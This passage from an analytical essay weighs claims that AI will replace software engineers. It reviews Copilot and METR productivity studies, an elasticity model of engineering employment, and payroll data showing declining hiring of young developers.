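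So the two positions are compatible if he tests the code heavily or only leaves code unread in software that doesn't matter much. Heavy testing is plausible, since he was already telling Claude Code to write tests and had said that untested code was as good as broken. He may also have changed his mind. In February he justified his alarm by saying that models "still make a ton of mistakes", and models improved a great deal over the next six months. But if he now ships code to clients after only glancing at a working screen, he is doing what he warned against.

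### How much of the work is left

Valdarrama's posts give a rough idea of what work remained once agents wrote the code. On 9 February 2026 he wrote that writing code was now "table stakes", and that agents also built the interface, sent emails, managed user accounts and monitored performance. The next day he estimated that building an agent is only 20% of the work, and that the other 80% is deploying it, keeping it running, handling failures, scaling it and knowing when it breaks.

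By Brooks's formula, an AI that did all of the building and nothing else would make such a job only 1.25 times as fast. But Valdarrama was talking about AI agents, which he finds ten times harder to deploy than any other software he has built. For an ordinary app, the work left after building is probably a smaller share. He also gave the estimate in a thread promoting Trigger.dev, whose platform handles much of that 80%.

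His consulting on open-source models supports the same conclusion. In January he described teams whose prototype worked well until they invited users, then slowed down and stopped. They blamed the model and tried another one, but the problem was how they were running it.

Agents are starting to do this part of the job too. Luu built a pipeline at work that turns a customer's support ticket into a proposed fix. A person still reviews every fix, and the pipeline has had no known false positives.

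## How have others answered, and what do studies of productivity and jobs show?

Few direct replies to Valdarrama survive. SuperX counts 951 replies and 884 quote posts under the January 2023 slogan but reproduces none of them. Most of the surviving replies are ones he chose to quote, such as the claim that people who understand architecture can vibe-code enterprise software, so they can't show how most readers reacted. In the LunarCrush copy, another user supports his complaint about untested software by describing a big company where the only testing was one man clicking through the app with a checklist before every release. The other critics and supporters were answering the general claim and may never have read him.

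### Critics and supporters of the same idea

Romero's *AI Won't Take Your Job, a Person Using AI Will* (2024) takes its title from a slogan that was a cliché by the end of that year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the last prominent person Romero had heard repeat it. Romero accepts that a human with automation beats a human without it, but he thinks a worker's most likely replacement is that same worker using AI, not someone else. He expects nearly everyone to use AI, often without noticing, because it will be part of everyday technology.

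If Romero is right, few people will be left who don't use AI, so the slogan will lose its threat. But this doesn't settle how many jobs there will be. Romero could imagine a freelancer using a swarm of bots to do the work of five or ten writers, and using AI too wouldn't be enough to protect those writers' jobs.

Josh Karamuth, a programmer, rejects the claim that AI won't replace programmers. In *AI will replace programmers. Here's how, and why*, Karamuth (2025) argues that programmers have the same faults as AI. He says that when programmers don't understand a feature, they guess, ship the wrong thing and wait for testers to complain. They also choose slow algorithms and rarely invent anything. He describes his own work as importing libraries and plugging in some logic. If companies can turn programmers' flawed code into working software by testing it and sending it back, he thinks they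 can do the same with AI's code. In his scenario, a founder with no technical background would generate the code and pass it to a quality assurance team.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't replace programmers because it makes mistakes, but it is weaker on who does the checking. Karamuth says the team could include former programmers, so some of the programmers he removes from the process may return under another job title. He also assumes the founder knows what the software should do.

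Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make the most developed case on Valdarrama's side in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They describe software development as a sandwich of deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, while people still have to make the decisions, check the result and answer for it. Valdarrama gives similar reasons, but he treats the design of complex systems as something engineers must keep doing, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put design in the layer that AI compresses.

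They also argue that the top layer can't get thinner. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every company can get it made cheaply, so competition moves to harder ones. Even if that's true, engineers may not be the ones who make the harder decisions, and the work may not take many people. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator. Cranes do need operators, but one operator lifts what used to take a whole crew.

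Their evidence on layoffs is stronger. They looked at cuts that companies or the press had blamed on AI, including about 4,000 jobs at Block and 1,000 at Snap, and found other explanations such as overhiring and pressure from investors. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. This fits Valdarrama's complaint about managers who fire their teams because somebody online said coding was dead.

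### Why does Anthropic still hire engineers?

On 24 January 2026, Valdarrama asked why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "keeps saying Software Engineering is dead" while the company is still hiring software engineers. Amodei had spoken at the World Economic Forum in Davos earlier that week. *We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that he began with "I think… I don't know…" and said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do end to end.

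This is a hedged forecast about tasks, not a claim that the occupation is dead. The press soon made it sound stronger. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei as saying that engineers were six to 12 months from "being obsolete", and Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, reported that he believed they might soon be "an extinct species". Valdarrama's version is similar, and it has some basis, because Amodei has also warned that "whole careers" may disappear, as quoted in The Lowdown Blog's *Anthropic Says Software Engineers Will Be Obsolete* (2026).

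Current hiring can't refute a forecast that AI will replace programmers, because companies hire for the work they have now. If an engineer costs $500,000 a year and brings in $800,000, a company should hire them even if it is certain it won't need them the year after, as long as letting them go costs less than $300,000. Similarly, Karamuth doesn't contradict himself by closing his post on the end of programming with an advertisement for his services as a programmer.

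Anthropic's hiring counts against the claim that engineers are already unnecessary. The company gets its own models before anyone else, and Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated. In May it still had about 429 engineering openings, by The Lowdown Blog's count. So a company can have AI write nearly all its code and still want engineers. But 429 openings at a fast-growing company don't show how many engineers it would have needed without AI. A better test would be whether it needs fewer engineers to produce the same amount of software. The twelve months in Amodei's forecast end in January 2027.

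In February, according to ITPro, Cherny replied to a user on X who wondered why Anthropic needed engineers if Claude wrote most of the code. The user may not have been Valdarrama. Cherny said somebody has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next, and that great engineers are "more important than ever".

Within two weeks, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny had also predicted that the title "software engineer" would start to give way to "builder" by the end of the year, and that this would be "painful for a lot of people". According to LeadDev, he later told Platformer that there would be 100 times more engineers than today if the word covers everyone who writes code or has agents write it, though he doesn't expect people to call them engineers. If Cherny is right, many of Valdarrama's students could lose the job they trained for even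 if Valdarrama is right that people are still needed to make software.

In *Is software engineering dead?*, an interview published by the University of Waterloo, the software engineering researcher Mei Nagappan makes Valdarrama's point more bluntly. Nagappan says technology executives are good at building models but "terrible at making predictions", and that they are still hiring engineers.

### Does AI make programmers more productive?

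Valdarrama's claim that AI makes programmers more productive is easier to test than his claim about their future. The best-known early figure comes from an experiment that GitHub and Microsoft researchers ran with an MIT economist in May and June 2022. They hired 95 freelancers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a difference of 55.8%.

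With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The task was also close to ideal for AI because it was small and standard, came with twelve tests that participants could see, and didn't require anyone to fit the code into an existing system or maintain it afterward. The researchers didn't measure code quality. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, finds that every later study of a broader population reported a lower figure than GitHub's.

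METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested nearly the opposite situation in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

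They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer. Afterward they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment underestimated their gain, guessing 35% when the measured gain was larger. These errors are a reason to be careful with Valdarrama's own estimates, such as the couple of days he thought ChatGPT had saved him in 2023.

METR's result applies to people who knew their code extremely well and to AI tools that are now far out of date. Becker and colleagues warned that it did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or how later models would perform. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they had held back important or daunting tasks because they feared having to do them without AI, and that citing the result even three months later would be a mistake.

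That problem seriously weakened the follow-up, which METR (2026) started in August 2025 with 57 developers, including 10 from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, so the experiment left out what may have been his largest gains.

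METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. Lower pay also discouraged some developers, and people running several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken. Most of the work probably predates the improvement in agents that Valdarrama noticed around December 2025. Together, the two studies suggest that even experts on familiar code went from losing time with AI to saving some within a year, but don't show how much time it saves them now.

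*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) is a much larger study that didn't ask anyone to give up AI. It followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks of Copilot use with the same person's weeks without it, which removes lasting differences in skill between people. It also adjusted for time spent coding and browsing. Compared with weeks without Copilot, engineers completed 21% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in weeks of light use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in their heaviest weeks, so the gain had almost leveled off at moderate use.

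Several checks support the result. Using Copilot in Word or Excel did not predict more pull requests, and an engineer's coding with Copilot barely predicted how many pull requests their teammates completed. The increase was greatest for changes that touched seven or more files, so engineers were probably not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But nobody assigned Copilot at random. An engineer might build a well-defined feature one week and track down a strange bug the next, and would use Copilot more and finish more changes in the first week even if Copilot did nothing. Heilman and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, acknowledge that they can't rule this out. On the other hand, because they held coding time constant, their figure leaves out any hours Copilot saved.

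Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output, and lines of code are a worse one. Valdarrama reportedly objected to counting lines on 9 June 2026, though the exact wording of his post has not been found. The objection is sound, since a 200-line program is usually better than a 1,000-line program that does the same thing. Anthropic raised a similar concern about the eightfold jump in productivity it had reported, warning that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" because counting lines rewards volume, according to Fortune (2026).

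Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which the use of AI agents was associated with eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If developers wrote code eight times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% increase in releases would mean that writing code had been about a quarter of the work. That is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spend anywhere from 9% to 61% of their time coding. But it is only a rough estimate, because releases vary in size and some of the extra code may have been padding.

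### Why productivity doesn't settle the number of jobs

Even a precise productivity figure isn't enough to predict how many engineers companies will employ. That depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper, which economists measure as the price elasticity of demand. A 1% fall in price raises the amount people buy by about 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if it is 1.5.

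Suppose, in an illustration that is not Valdarrama's, that output per engineer rises by a factor of g, wages stay the same, and the price of software falls to 1/g of what it was. If demand has elasticity e, people buy g^e times as much software. Because each engineer produces g times as much, employment changes by a factor of g^e / g, or g^(e − 1).

If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as productive, 100 jobs become about 82 when the elasticity e is 0.5 and about 122 when it is 1.5. When e is 1, the number of jobs stays the same. A larger productivity gain magnifies the effect in either direction, so if engineers become three times as productive, the same two elasticities give about 58 and 173 jobs.

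The formula assumes that companies pass their savings on through lower prices. If they keep the savings and sell no more software than before, a 1.5-fold productivity gain leaves only 67 of the 100 jobs. The formula also assumes that engineers make all the extra software. If shop managers and teachers make some of it with AI agents, demand for software can rise sharply without creating engineering jobs.

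Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software to be elastic. They point out that programming jobs in the United States grew from almost none around 1950 to millions while programming kept getting easier. Farming lost jobs to machines because people can eat only so much, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable limit on demand for software. We can't estimate e from this history, because computers also became cheaper and the internet arrived, so demand would have grown even if programmers had been no more productive.

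### What has happened to developer jobs so far

The number of developers in the United States is still growing, but more slowly than it would have without AI. Federal Reserve economists estimate the difference at about 3 percentage points a year since ChatGPT, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. The method misses self-employed developers, so part of the gap may be people starting their own companies. If the estimate is right and the formula's assumptions hold, the elasticity has so far been below 1, which is not what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. It could still rise, since companies need time to find uses for cheaper software.

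Older data from ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, look worse and show that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. But coding agents were barely in use by then, so AI can explain little of that decline.

The clearest warning is about people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined ADP payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but had grown about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

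These figures cover all AI-exposed occupations, including customer service, and the gap remains when the researchers leave out computer jobs. According to a newsletter by Sivan, the original version of the study found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025.

The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from firing them. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's findings about layoffs less reassuring, because layoff notices don't include people who never got a first job. In New York State, where companies must say whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, only 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers had lost their jobs at a company that said yes.

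Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), they add that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

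They suggest that AI is best at knowledge people have already written down, which is most of what a new graduate has, and worse at what people learn on the job. Their data fit this, since experienced workers have gained jobs in occupations that rely on practice. This partly supports Valdarrama, who expects engineers with deep understanding to win, but it raises a doubt about his advice to study the fundamentals, because much of what a course can teach is already written down.

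In an early study of Copilot, Peng and colleagues found signs that less experienced programmers gained the most, and thought the tool might help people enter the profession. Newcomers may well have become more productive, but employers seem to be hiring fewer of them.

If Valdarrama is right that companies will still need people who can judge software, the drop in junior hiring could hurt companies too. Nagappan calls it "very short-sighted", because companies will want experienced developers in ten years and nobody will have trained them. In the conference talk *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, Allan (2026) adds that juniors who are hired may learn less if they rely on AI, which would leave fewer people able to oversee the AI.
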